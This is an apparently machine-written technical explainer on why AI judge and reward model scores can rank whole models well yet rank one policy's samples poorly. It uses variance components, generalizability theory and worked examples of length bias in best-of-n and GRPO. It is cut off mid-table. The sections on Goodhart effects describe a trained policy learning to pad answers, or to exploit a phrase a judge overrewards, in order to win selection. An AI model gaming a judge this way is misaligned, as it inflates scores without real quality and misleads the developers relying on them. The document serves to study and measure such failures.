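# Within-prompt and between-model quality variance in AI judge scores

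## What a judge score is made of, and the two comparisons it is used for

An AI judge is a model that scores an answer or picks the better of two. Developers use judges for work that no program can check, such as a summary or a piece of advice, because human graders are slow and expensive. Some judges are ordinary chat models. The developer sends the model grading instructions, a question and one or two answers, and takes the grade from its reply. This is called LLM-as-a-judge. Other judges are reward models, which are language models with an output layer that returns a single number. Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same question, adjusting it to give the higher number to the answer that people preferred (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

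A team can use a judge's scores to compare models or to compare several answers from one model. A judge that compares models well may still compare one model's answers poorly, because those answers usually differ much less in quality than the models do.

The prompt is the text a model has to answer. The policy is the language model being trained, and the judge ranks its answers. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the policy writes a different answer each time it receives the same prompt. Each of these answers is called a sample.

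### Comparing models, and comparing one model's answers

To compare models, an evaluator gives each of them the same few hundred prompts, has the judge grade the answers, and averages the grades. The result is one number for the whole comparison, and an error on any single prompt hardly matters as long as the errors are not all in the same direction. Yorke (2026) studied a typical case in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, using 500 prompts from the benchmark Arena-Hard v2.0, fixed answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, and GPT-4.1 as the judge.

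Training instead requires the judge to identify the better answers among several that the policy gives to the same prompt. In best-of-n selection, the developer samples n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. A chat product can do this when it responds and show the user only that answer. If the developer then fine-tunes the policy on the selected answers, the method is called rejection sampling. Lambert reports successful rejection sampling runs with 10 to 30 or more samples per prompt.

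Best-of-n selection can gain only from quality differences among the answers to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, gives the example of four answers with true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Perfect selection yields 0.90. If a judge gives all four the same top score, the choice is random and yields about 0.74 on average. That judge's scores may still correlate well with quality over the whole dataset if they are higher on prompts that models answer well than on prompts they answer badly.

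Group-relative training uses the same comparison in reinforcement learning. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from DeepSeek, the policy writes a group of samples for one prompt and the judge scores each of them. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, so adding ten points to every score in the group would not change the results. Training then makes samples with a positive result more likely and samples with a negative result less likely.

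Yorke's experiment shows that a judge's overall score can be stable even when many of its individual verdicts change. Rerunning the same judge with unchanged instructions moved the overall score by about one point out of 100, but 21.2% of the prompts changed outcome between a win, a tie and a loss. Between the first two runs, 105 prompts changed, 56 towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini, so the changes mostly cancelled in the average. This cancellation would not have protected anyone who used the individual verdicts as training labels. The pairs came from two different models, so the experiment does not measure how well a judge separates two samples from one policy. Where those samples are closer in quality, a smaller error can change the verdict.

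### Noise, offset and bias

Three kinds of error can enter a score, and they need different remedies.

Judge noise is variation in the score when the same judge scores the same sample again. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured it directly by having two small OpenAI models score the same answers to 29 questions 50 times. Some noise comes from the random choice of words in the judge's reply, and developers often set the judge's temperature to zero to remove it. That does not fully work on hosted models. Yorke's judge ran at temperature zero throughout, and its scores still varied. Noise does not consistently raise or lower scores, so averaging several repeat scores reduces it.

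A judge offset is a constant leniency or severity that applies equally to every sample a judge scores. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, the judge Mistral-Large-3 gave an average faithfulness score of 0.898, while the judge GPT-4o Mini gave 0.823. Noise is unlikely to explain this gap of 0.075, which persisted across samples, because one judge's repeat scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of only about 0.043. *GREP* (2026), a method for grading computer-generated rooms, reports that changing the judge from GPT-5.6 Sol to Claude Fable 5 similarly shifted the absolute scores while the relative comparisons held, although the test covered only six scenes.

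Real judges fit this definition only roughly. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) had five models score one another's answers on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions graded from 1 to 10. GPT-5.2 as judge gave Gemini 3 Flash an average of 8.20 and the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B an average of 6.09. Qwen gave both an average of 8.02, so no constant added to its scores would reproduce GPT-5.2's. The offset is therefore an average tendency, and the disagreement that remains after removing it can still affect a ranking.

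Feature bias is a repeatable change in score caused by a feature of the answer, beyond what the feature adds to quality. Length is the standard example. A longer answer may deserve a higher score because it covers more, so only the points the judge awards beyond that count as bias. Researchers have also documented biases towards certain formatting, towards answers from the judge's own model family and, in pairwise judging, towards a position in the pair. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Yagubyan found that the answer shown first won the majority of trials on 21 of 29 questions. Evaluators can deal with position bias by showing each pair in both orders, but they cannot swap length in the same way because it is part of the answer.

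Scoring the same sample repeatedly does not reduce feature bias, because every score contains the full bias. The bias also varies with the feature, so it differs from sample to sample, unlike a judge offset, which is constant by definition.

### A worked example

The table below uses invented numbers. Models A and B each answer an easy prompt and a hard prompt three times, and one noiseless judge scores all 12 samples out of 100. The baseline for true quality is 80 on the easy prompt and 50 on the hard one. Model A's answers average 5 points above the baseline and model B's average 5 below it, and the three samples for each model and prompt differ from that average by +2, 0 and −2. The judge has a constant leniency bias of 4 points and adds another point for every 100 words, although length adds nothing to quality in this example.

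| Model and prompt | Sample | True quality | Words | Judge score | Quality minus group mean | Score minus group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, easy | 1 | 87 | 200 | 93 | +2 | 0 |
| A, easy | 2 | 85 | 300 | 92 | 0 | −1 |
| A, easy | 3 | 83 | 700 | 94 | −2 | +1 |
| A, hard | 1 | 57 | 500 | 66 | +2 | +3 |
| A, hard | 2 | 55 | 400 | 63 | 0 | 0 |
| A, hard | 3 | 53 | 300 | 60 | −2 | −3 |
| B, easy | 1 | 77 | 300 | 84 | +2 | +1 |
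| B, easy | 2 | 75 | 300 | 82 | 0 | −1 |
| B, easy | 3 | 73 | 600 | 83 | −2 | 0 |
| B, hard | 1 | 47 | 200 | 53 | +2 | 0 |
| B, hard | 2 | 45 | 500 | 54 | 0 | +1 |
| B, hard | 3 | 43 | 500 | 52 | −2 | −1 |

This judge compares the models correctly. Model A averages 78 and model B averages 68, and this 10-point gap matches the gap in true quality (70 against 60). The judge's leniency raises both averages equally, and so does its length bias, because both models write 400 words on average.

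As a way to choose among one model's samples, it is right in two groups out of four. Take model A's first and third samples on the easy prompt:

- Sample 3: 80 (prompt) + 5 (model) − 2 (sample) + 4 (offset) + 7 (length) = 94
- Sample 1: 80 (prompt) + 5 (model) + 2 (sample) + 4 (offset) + 2 (length) = 93

Subtracting one line from the other cancels the 80, the 5 and the 4. A harder prompt or a harsher judge would not have changed the difference, because it would have lowered both scores equally. The difference consists of −4 points of quality and +5 points of length bias, so the worst of the three samples wins by one point. On the hard prompt, model A's longest sample happens to be its best, so the bias widens a real lead of 4 points to 6 without changing the ranking.

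GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, which gives the mis-scored group more weight than its narrow spread otherwise would. Model A's scores have a standard deviation of 1 on the easy prompt and 3 on the hard one. After division, the long, poor sample on the easy prompt and the best sample on the hard prompt both get a value of +1, so training would push the policy towards both equally. Lambert notes that the division favours groups with little variation in their scores, and that a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves it out.

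The cancellation also requires all the samples to answer the same prompt, and some selection methods compare answers to different prompts. In an example of rejection sampling with five prompts and four answers to each, Lambert compares keeping the best answer to every prompt with keeping the five highest-scoring answers overall. The second method keeps two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best answer scored 0.6. Prompt difficulty affects which answers it keeps, and reward model scores are a weak basis for comparing answers across prompts. The usual training objective depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding ten points to every answer to one prompt would not change it.

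The same judge must also score every sample in a group. Zhu and colleagues recommend rotating a panel of judges so that each scores an equal share of the answers and their offsets cancel in the benchmark average. This works well for a model average, but it would put the offsets back into comparisons between samples in a group. Gemini 3 Flash's answers on MT-Bench averaged 9.88 with Gemini as the judge and 8.02 with Qwen. If those two judges scored different samples for one prompt, nearly two points of the difference between the samples' scores could come from the choice of judge. A panel can still rank samples safely if every judge scores every sample.

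With one prompt and one judge, the noise and the feature bias remain, and averaging repeated scores reduces the noise. Whether the bias matters depends on how large it is relative to the quality differences being compared. The between-model spread is the standard deviation of average quality across different models on the same prompts, about 7 points in the example. The within-prompt quality spread is the standard deviation of true quality among one policy's samples for the same prompt, which is 2 points in every group of the example. If model B had written 500 more words per answer, the bias would have cut model A's lead from 10 points to 5, and A would still have won. But among model A's own samples for the easy prompt, a difference of 500 words was enough to give the worst answer the highest score. A team therefore can't tell from a judge's record at ranking models whether its scores are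 fit for training. The team has to know how large the bias is relative to the within-prompt quality spread.

### Two meanings of "within-prompt variance"

Papers on judges use the word "within" for two different kinds of variance, both of which arise on a single prompt and could be called "within-prompt variance". In Landesberg's analysis, "within-context variance" refers to differences among the candidate answers to one prompt, and it makes up 26% of the variance in the judge's scores. In Yagubyan's, "within-judge run-to-run variance" refers to variation among repeat verdicts by one judge on the same fixed answers. The distinction matters because selection relies on differences among answers, and variation among repeat scores obscures those differences. A single round of scoring cannot separate the two. Landesberg's main analysis uses one score per answer, so the 26% includes any judge noise.

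*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) measures variation across responses separately from variation across repeat scores of the same response. It collects three fresh responses to each prompt and has each response scored three times. For every model tested, the variation across responses ("Scrape Var") was larger than the variation across repeat scores ("Eval Var"), by a factor of roughly 1.6 to 3.1.

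From here on, "within-prompt" refers only to differences among samples for the same prompt, and "judge noise" refers to variation among repeat scores of one sample. Even without noise, within-prompt variance in scores is not the same as within-prompt variance in quality. In the table, the quality of Model A's samples spans 2 points on both prompts, but their scores span 1 point on the easy prompt and 3 on the hard one, because the length bias favors the worse samples on the easy prompt and the better samples on the hard one.

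## Estimating the components from repeated samples and repeated scores

To find out how well a judge separates one policy's samples, a team needs several samples for each prompt and several judge scores for each sample. The team can then estimate how much of the spread in scores comes from differences between samples and how much comes from judge noise.

### The score equation

For one judge working from fixed grading instructions, each score is the sum of six terms:

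score = overall mean + prompt + model + model-by-prompt interaction + sample + judge noise

The overall mean is the judge's average score across the whole dataset, and it includes the judge offset. Every other term is a deviation that averages to zero. The prompt term is positive for a prompt on which the models generally score well, and the model term is positive for a model that scores well across prompts. The interaction term is the difference between a model's average score on a prompt and the score predicted from the overall mean, the prompt term and the model term. For example, a model that is weak overall but good at SQL will have a positive interaction term on a database question. The sample term is the difference between one answer's long-run average score and the average for all the answers the same model could write to that prompt. The rest of the score is judge noise.

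If the terms are independent, their variances, called variance components, add up to the total variance in scores. The component for the sample term is called the stable sample variance because that term stays the same however often the judge scores the answer.

Models and prompts are crossed, meaning every model answers every prompt, so an evaluator can average over prompts to compare models, or over models to compare prompts. Samples are nested within a model and a prompt. Model A's first answer to one prompt has no connection to its first answer to another prompt, or to model B's first answer, so the equation has no effect for "sample 1" shared across prompts or models. Repeat scores are nested within samples for the same reason.

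A team that only wants to rank one policy's samples can leave out the other models. The prompt, model and interaction terms then merge into one number per prompt, which doesn't affect the ranking.

### Generalizability theory

Psychologists developed this kind of analysis, called generalizability theory, for tests of people, where a mark depends on the candidate, the question and the examiner. *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (Cronbach, Gleser and Nanda, 1972) gave the first comprehensive account. Classical test theory had combined every source of error into a single term, so testers could not tell whether to add questions or examiners.

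*Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2025), a teaching module that first appeared in 1992, uses the example of a writing test in which the same raters mark every candidate's answers to the same essay questions. A G ("generalizability") study first estimates the variance components from a trial run. A D ("decision") study then predicts how dependable the marks would be with other numbers of questions and raters, by dividing each error component by the number of questions, raters or both that the final mark averages over. In Brennan's invented data, the ranking of candidates changes more from question to question (variance 0.15) than from rater to rater (0.04), so adding questions makes the marks more dependable than adding raters does.

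Brennan summarises dependability with the generalizability coefficient, which is the variance of what the test is meant to measure divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. For the writing test with two raters, the coefficient is 0.74 with three questions and 0.82 with six.

The coefficient depends on the object of measurement, which in Brennan's test is the candidate. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) applies the theory to AI judges with the system as the object, where a system is a model with a particular prompt configuration. Differences between one system's answers to a question then count as error. When a judge ranks samples for training, those differences are the object of measurement, and differences between systems are irrelevant. The same set of scores can therefore have a high coefficient for models and a low one for samples.

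### Why it takes two samples and two scores

The table below shows what an evaluator can separate when several models answer the same prompts.

| Samples per prompt | Scores per sample | What the data can separate |
|---|---|---|
| One | One | Nothing: interaction, sample and noise form a single sum |
| One | Two or more | Noise from the rest, but interaction and sample form a single sum |
| Two or more | One | Interaction from the rest, but sample and noise form a single sum |
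| Two or more | Two or more | Interaction, sample and noise |

With one sample per prompt, a low-scoring answer may reflect the model's weakness on that prompt or an unlucky draw. If the judge scores each sample only once, a gap between two answers may last or disappear on rescoring. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, similarly explains that when each model tries each question once and answers are marked right or wrong, nobody can distinguish a particular gap in a model's knowledge from bad luck.

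Studies of judges often repeat only the sampling or only the scoring. Anand collected three scores per answer from each judge, because judge noise can't be estimated from a single run. But apart from a control experiment, each system wrote only one answer per question, so Anand's system-by-question interaction includes differences between samples. Yagubyan's 50 repeat scores also give a good measure of judge noise. The variance between questions includes genuine differences in answer quality, the difficulty of the questions, and anything else about the answers that the judge consistently rewards, but Yagubyan interprets it as differences in quality alone.

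### The estimators

The calculation is easiest to follow on a single prompt. The invented scores below are on a 10-point scale.

| Sample | First score | Second score | Mean | Variance of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 8 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 7.5 | 0.5 |

The judge noise variance is the average of the last column, 0.50. Statisticians call this a pooled variance.

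The four sample means have a variance of 0.33, but some of that is noise as well. Averaging two scores halves the noise variance without removing it, so 0.50 ÷ 2 = 0.25 of the variance in the means is left over from the noise. Subtracting it leaves a stable sample variance of 0.08. In general:

- Judge noise variance = average variance of the repeat scores for one sample
- Stable sample variance = variance of the sample means within a prompt − (judge noise variance ÷ scores per sample)

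Each variance is computed by dividing by the number of values minus one. A single prompt gives a very rough estimate, so the team averages both quantities over all its prompts before subtracting. To estimate the interaction when there are several models, the team takes each model's average score on each prompt, removes the model and prompt averages, and computes the variance of what remains. It then subtracts the variance of the sample means, divided by the number of samples, to get the interaction variance.

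A team that skipped the subtraction would mistake leftover noise for differences between samples. The Stanford AIMS Lab describes the same problem in estimates of models' abilities, which are more spread out than the abilities themselves because each estimate includes error.

Repeat scores must also come from new replies. The gateway that passed Anand's requests to model providers stored replies to save money and time. At first, 99.8% of the repeat measurements contained an exact copy of an earlier reply, so the estimated judge noise was zero. Anand caught the problem because the logs included an identifier for every response.

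### A judge that is precise about models and unreliable about samples

Suppose a team scores each sample twice and finds, averaged over its prompts, a judge noise variance of 0.50 and a variance of sample means of 0.35. The stable sample variance is then 0.35 − 0.50 ÷ 2 = 0.10.

Reliability is the stable sample variance divided by the sum of the stable sample variance and the noise variance. For a single score it is 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.50), or 0.17. Averaging eight scores cuts the noise variance to 0.0625 and raises reliability to 0.62. The last column of the next table gives the chance that the judge ranks two random samples in the same order as their long-run average scores, compared with 50% for guessing. This calculation assumes that the sample and noise terms are both normally distributed.

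| Scores averaged per sample | Noise variance | Reliability | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 63% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 68% |
| 8 | 0.0625 | 0.62 | 79% |
| 20 | 0.025 | 0.80 | 85% |

Now suppose the team uses this judge to compare models. Each model answers the same 40 prompts with four samples per prompt and two scores per sample, and the interaction variance is 0.40. The mean for each model averages over 40 prompts, 160 samples and 320 scores, so its error variance is:

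0.40 ÷ 40 + 0.10 ÷ 160 + 0.50 ÷ 320 = 0.0100 + 0.0006 + 0.0016 = 0.0122

The square root of this, about 0.11, is the standard error of the model's mean. It excludes prompt difficulty because a harder set of prompts would lower every model's mean by the same amount. Judge noise is the largest of the three components in a single score, but it accounts for only about an eighth of the error in the model's mean.

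If two models' long-run average scores differ by 0.3 points, the judge will put the models in the right order about 97% of the time, compared with about 62% for two samples with the same gap that it scores once each. If the models' long-run averages have a standard deviation of 0.5, the generalizability coefficient for models is 0.95, compared with a reliability of 0.17 for samples scored once.

An evaluator who only wants to compare models has little reason to collect the repeats. Using 80 prompts with one sample and one score each would also give a standard error of about 0.11, with 80 scores per model instead of 320. This design, shown in the first row of the earlier table, is sensible for a leaderboard, but the evaluator can't use it to learn how the judge scores different samples for the same prompt.

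Reliability also depends on which answers the judge scores. If the noise variance stayed at 0.50 but the policy's samples had a stable variance of 0.50, the same judge's single-score reliability would rise from 0.17 to 0.50. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026; a different Zhu from the lead author of *CyclicJudge*) demonstrates this in a simulation using KR-20, a related statistic that measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank a set of answers. The judge's error rate stayed at 4.72%, but KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 as the spread of quality among the answers varied. Zhu criticises another research group for treating a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model is unfit to judge, since the number also depends on the answers. For a training team, the relevant reliability is the one measured on its own policy's samples.

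### Gaps in the data, negative estimates and intervals

The formulas above assume a balanced design, in which every prompt has the same number of samples and every sample has the same number of scores. Judges sometimes return a reply that the software can't read, and requests time out, so real data have gaps. The tutorial *Unbalanced and Missing Data Generalizability Analyses* illustrates unbalanced data with Henderson's 1953 records of butterfat from four herds of cows, in which the number of cows varied between combinations of herd and sire.

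The usual tool for uneven data is restricted maximum likelihood, or REML. It searches for the variance components under which the observed scores are most probable, and it allows for the fact that the averages come from the same data. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, uses REML through lmer, a function in the statistical language R. For the score equation in this section, the formula would be:

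`score ~ model + (1 | prompt) + (1 | prompt:model) + (1 | sample_id)`

Each answer has its own `sample_id`, and the residual variance is the judge noise. The terms in brackets are random effects, meaning their levels are treated as a sample from a larger population. Messing treats benchmark items this way because the conclusions should extend to items outside the benchmark. Models are fixed effects because evaluators choose them deliberately and rarely want to generalise to models at large. This also avoids estimating a variance from very few models. Even with 42 systems, Anand's interval for the between-system variance was wider than the estimate itself.

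REML can't correct for missing scores that follow a pattern. In Zhu's study of checklist grading, the judge's output was unreadable for 30 of 210 answers. All 30 belonged to three questions, two of which were left with no scores. If a judge tends to fail on long or unusual samples, the remaining scores will understate how much the policy's samples differ.

Subtraction can produce a negative variance estimate. If the four samples in the small table had all averaged 7.5, the estimate would have been 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. A true variance can't be negative, so researchers usually report zero. Zhu and colleagues did so for the answers of Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on MT-Bench, and they caution that the zeros mean the differences between samples were negligible relative to the residual, not that there were none.

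Zhu and colleagues may also have subtracted too much. They had five judges score each answer once and used the disagreement between judges in place of repeat scores. A judge that is unusually lenient on one prompt adds to that disagreement but not to the spread among the prompt's samples, because it raises all their scores equally. Subtracting the whole disagreement therefore pushes down the estimate of the variance among samples. Repeat scores from one judge avoid this problem.

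A small dataset can also produce an estimate of zero by chance. The worked example's 320 scores per model were plenty for comparing models, but if the scores are normally distributed, the stable sample variance of 0.10 for any one model has a standard error of about 0.05. The 95% interval is then roughly 0 to 0.20, so the judge's single-score reliability could be anywhere from almost 0 to nearly 0.3. Halving the standard error would take about 160 prompts.

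A bootstrap gives an interval without assuming that scores are normally distributed. The team draws prompts at random from its own list, with replacement, until it has as many as it started with. It recalculates the components, repeats this at least a thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Each time the team draws a prompt, it has to include all of that prompt's samples and scores. Resampling individual scores would treat eight scores from one prompt as eight independent pieces of evidence, and the interval would usually be too narrow. Zhu's checklist study resampled whole questions for this reason. Only 13 questions had usable answers, so Zhu warns that the data could not rule out moderate differences between the judge and an error-free grader.

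Even a precise average of the noise can hide variation between prompts. Messing estimated noise separately for each hazard category in a safety benchmark and found a variance of 0.001 for specialised advice and 0.033 for sex crimes. The grading scale also affects the estimates, because a judge that gives almost every answer 10 out of 10 will show little noise and little sample variance, however much the answers differ. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that an additive equation fits poorly near the ends of a bounded scale.

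### Why repeat scoring cannot reveal a bias

The sample term contains everything about an answer that affects the judge's score the same way each time, including feature bias as well as quality. For example, the effect of a length bias recurs every time an answer is scored and differs between samples, so it counts as stable sample variance rather than noise.

The noiseless judge in the earlier table of 12 answers would have a reliability of 1, even though its length bias made it rank the worst of model A's easy-prompt answers first. The stable sample variance can also understate the differences in quality, as it did for those easy-prompt answers, because the bias cancelled part of the differences.

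In Zhu's checklist study, consistent errors raised a reliability statistic in real data. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded short science answers against ten-item checklists, and nearly all its errors were credit given for points the answer had not made. If the same number of errors had been scattered at random, KR-20 would have averaged 0.470. The judge's errors instead clustered within answers and questions, and KR-20 was 0.522, almost the same as the 0.523 for error-free grading. Zhu considers the close match partly a coincidence. KR-20 also compares checklist items within one round of grading, so it does not test repeat scoring. In both cases, though, errors that a judge repeats within an answer look like a property of the answer.

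Repeated scoring reveals a bias only when the repeats vary its cause. For example, showing the judge a pair in both orders reveals position bias, and rewording the grading instructions reveals sensitivity to their wording.

Adding other judges has a similar limit. Comparing judges can reveal a bias that only one of them has, but Stanford AIMS Lab points out that two judges may agree closely because they share a bias. In the equation Zhu and colleagues use, a constant bias shared by the whole panel becomes part of the model's average score, and comparisons within the panel cannot detect it. Messing likewise treats a judge's correctness as a question for external ground truth.

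Two judges could both match the worked example, with a stable sample variance of 0.10 and a noise variance of 0.50, but differ in how much of the stable variance is quality. Suppose all 0.10 is quality for the first judge, while for the second 0.02 is quality and 0.08 is a length bias unrelated to quality. Repeat scoring would give both judges the same components and the same reliability. But after eight scores per sample, the first judge's averages would have a correlation of 0.78 with true quality among samples for the same prompt, and the second judge's only 0.35. With unlimited repeats, the first correlation would approach 1 and the second would never exceed 0.45. A team needs reference labels to tell these judges apart, or controlled edits that change an answer's length but not its quality.

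## When a small bias decides which sample wins

How often a feature bias overturns the ranking of one policy's samples depends on how much their quality varies within a prompt, how large the bias is and how noisy the judge is.

For samples that one policy writes for one prompt, subtracting the prompt's average leaves three terms of the score:

score = quality + feature bias + judge noise

Quality and feature bias make up the sample term in the earlier equation. The calculations below assume that all three are normally distributed and that one point of quality adds one point to the score. Rescaling makes the second assumption true for any judge whose scores rise linearly with quality.

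### A bias unrelated to quality

Suppose a judge grades on a ten-point scale and favours long answers. The true quality of the policy's samples for a prompt has a standard deviation (SD) of 0.2 points. A sample that is one SD (150 words) longer than average receives 0.3 unearned points. The judge noise has a variance of 0.03. These numbers are invented.

| Source | SD | Variance | Share of score variance |
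|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.20 | 0.04 | 25% |
| Length bias | 0.30 | 0.09 | 56% |
| Judge noise | 0.17 | 0.03 | 19% |
| Score | 0.40 | 0.16 | 100% |

If length and noise are both unrelated to quality, only the quality term of the score varies with quality. The covariance of score and quality is therefore just the quality variance. A correlation is the covariance divided by both SDs, so:

within-prompt correlation = quality variance ÷ (score SD × quality SD) = quality SD ÷ score SD

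In the example this is 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.50. The square of the correlation, 0.25, is quality's share of the score variance.

For normally distributed scores, the correlation also determines how often the judge puts two random samples in the right order:

chance of the right order = ½ + arcsin(correlation) ÷ π

The arcsine is in radians. A correlation of 0.50 gives 67%.

This judge has a reliability of 0.81 (0.13 ÷ 0.16), but even unlimited repeat scores would raise the correlation only to 0.55 and the chance of ordering two samples correctly to 69%. Removing the length bias and leaving all the noise would raise them much more, to 0.76 and 77%.

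### When longer answers are also better

Length often does go with quality. Write Q for the quality SD, b for the bias in points per SD of length, N for the noise variance and ρ for the correlation between length and quality among the samples. The bias now varies with quality too, which adds bρQ to the covariance of score and quality and 2bρQ to the score variance. Dividing as before gives:

within-prompt correlation = (Q + bρ) ÷ √(Q² + b² + 2bρQ + N)

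With ρ at zero this is the earlier formula. The next table keeps the example's other numbers and changes only ρ.

| Correlation of length with quality | Correlation of score with quality | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 77% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 67% |
| −0.5 | 0.16 | 55% |

An unbiased judge with the same noise would have a correlation of 0.76 between score and quality in every row. The bias barely lowers that correlation in the first row, where longer samples tend to be better, but it ruins the ranking in the last. A smaller bias of 0.1 points would raise the first row's correlation to 0.79, because length is a clue to quality that the noise does not affect. If ρ fell below −Q ÷ b, which is −0.67 here, the correlation would be negative and the judge would tend to score worse samples higher. Padding could make ρ this negative if the policy writes more when it doesn't have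 the answer.

The favourable case is less secure once training starts. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a situation in which informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model learns to use length as a sign of quality. Selecting on its scores then produces longer answers that are no better. The paper calls this causal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less useful once people optimise for it. The effect requires a policy that can add words without adding information. A policy can learn to do this in training, and ρ then falls. When a developer only chooses among samples the policy has already written, the longer ones still tend to be more informative, so the correlation still helps.

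### The same judge on a pool of models

Now suppose the judge scores answers to the same prompt from many models, some much better than others, so quality has an SD of 1.0. The bias and noise are the same as before, and length is still unrelated to quality. The score variance is 1.00 + 0.09 + 0.03 = 1.12, of which quality makes up 89%. The scores have a correlation of 0.945 with quality, and the judge orders two random answers correctly 89% of the time.

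The judge is the same in both cases and makes errors of the same size. The drop from 0.945 to 0.50 is an effect statisticians call range restriction. For example, an entrance exam can predict grades well across all applicants but poorly among admitted students, because those students are so similar to each other.

A formula links the two correlations. Let r be the correlation in the pool and u the ratio of the within-prompt quality SD to the pool's quality SD. The pool correlation fixes the variance of everything in the score except quality, which must equal the pool's quality variance × (1 − r²) ÷ r². Adding that error to the smaller quality variance, and dividing through by the pool's, gives:

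within-prompt correlation = u × r ÷ √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

With r = 0.945 and u = 0.2, the numerator is 0.189 and the denominator is 0.378, which gives 0.50 again. The table below applies the formula to policies that differ in how similar their samples are.

| Quality SD of the answers | Correlation with quality | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (the pool) | 0.94 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 81% |
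| 0.2 | 0.50 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 59% |

Only reference labels on the policy's own samples give the judge's actual within-prompt correlation. Estimating it from a published correlation across models and a guess at u is unreliable, because the formula requires the error variance to be the same in both groups. Models differ in how much they write, so length will often vary more in the pool than among one policy's samples. If it varied twice as much, the pool correlation would be 0.85, and the formula would predict a within-prompt correlation of 0.31 when the true figure was still 0.50. The formula would instead overestimate the within-prompt correlation if the judge graded subtle differences less accurately than obvious ones.

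### What best-of-four selects

The highest of four draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.03 SDs above the mean. The judge's scores have an SD of 0.4, so the winning score is on average 0.41 points above the prompt's average.

Each component contributes to that lead in proportion to its share of the score variance:

- quality: 25% of 0.41, or 0.10 points
- length bias: 56% of 0.41, or 0.23 points
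- judge noise: 19% of 0.41, or 0.08 points

Perfect selection would have gained 1.03 × 0.2 = 0.21 points of quality, so the judge's recovery is 50%. Recovery equals the within-prompt correlation under these assumptions. The general formulas, with m for the expected maximum and S for the score SD, are:

quality gain = m × within-prompt correlation × Q

shift in the feature, in SDs = m × (b + ρQ) ÷ S

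With ρ at zero, the second formula gives 1.03 × 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.77. The winning answers are on average about 116 words (0.77 SDs) longer than the policy's usual answers. The judge was meant to select for quality, but its choices raise quality by only half an SD, which is less than they raise length.

Drawing more samples increases the winner's advantage in quality and its extra length in the same proportion. The expected maximum is 1.42 SDs above the mean for eight samples and 1.77 for 16. With 16 samples, the winner would be 0.18 points better than average and 1.32 SDs longer, and recovery would still be 50%.

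Winners can be longer than average even when the judge is unbiased. If ρ is 0.5, the best samples tend to be long, so perfect selection would lengthen the answers by 0.51 SDs. The judge in the example would lengthen them by 0.88 SDs, and only the difference of 0.37 SDs comes from its errors.

### Regressional Goodhart

The gap between the winner's score and its quality is an example of regressional Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a measure can fail to improve the goal behind it. Regressional Goodhart is the mildest, and arises whenever the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated. In the paper's simplest model, the measure is the goal plus normally distributed noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for high noise. Everything in the judge's score other than quality plays the role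 of noise here, and it accounts for 0.31 of the winner's 0.41-point lead.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, illustrates the problem with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. The paper calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat and recommends using Bayes' rule to estimate the goal from the measure, then acting on that estimate. For the example judge, this means multiplying each sample's lead by 0.25, which lowers the forecast gain from 0.41 points to a more realistic 0.10. But this does not change the order of the samples, so the same one wins.

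The estimate can change the winner only if it uses information beyond the score, such as length, which is readily available. If the team knows that the judge adds 0.3 points per SD of length, it can subtract that amount from each score before ranking. The correlation with quality rises from 0.50 to 0.76, and so does recovery. This correction is only as good as the team's estimate of the bias. If the team subtracts the whole association between score and length, it also removes the credit that longer answers deserve.

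Assuming a normal distribution may understate the problem, because under it the winner's expected quality keeps rising as n grows. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often extreme errors occur. With long-tailed errors, optimising the measure hard can become useless for the goal or even harmful to it, which they call the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law.

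A judge error that barely shows up in tests on small groups of samples can often decide which sample wins in large ones. Suppose that one sample in 100, regardless of its quality, contains a phrase that makes the judge add three points. With four samples per prompt, about 4% of prompts have at least one such sample. With 64 samples the figure is 47%, and with 300 it is 95%. Three points is more than seven times the ordinary score SD, so a sample with the phrase nearly always wins, even though its quality is on average no better than a random sample's.

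### Repeated rounds

After fine-tuning the policy on the winners, a developer may draw new samples and repeat the process. The noise in the winning scores does not pass to the next round because it is not a property of the answers, but the policy can learn their extra length.

The simplest assumption is that each round moves the policy's average to the winners' average and that the new samples vary as much as the old ones did. Every round then adds the same amounts.

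| Rounds | Gain in quality | Gain with perfect selection | Gain in average judge score | Increase in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
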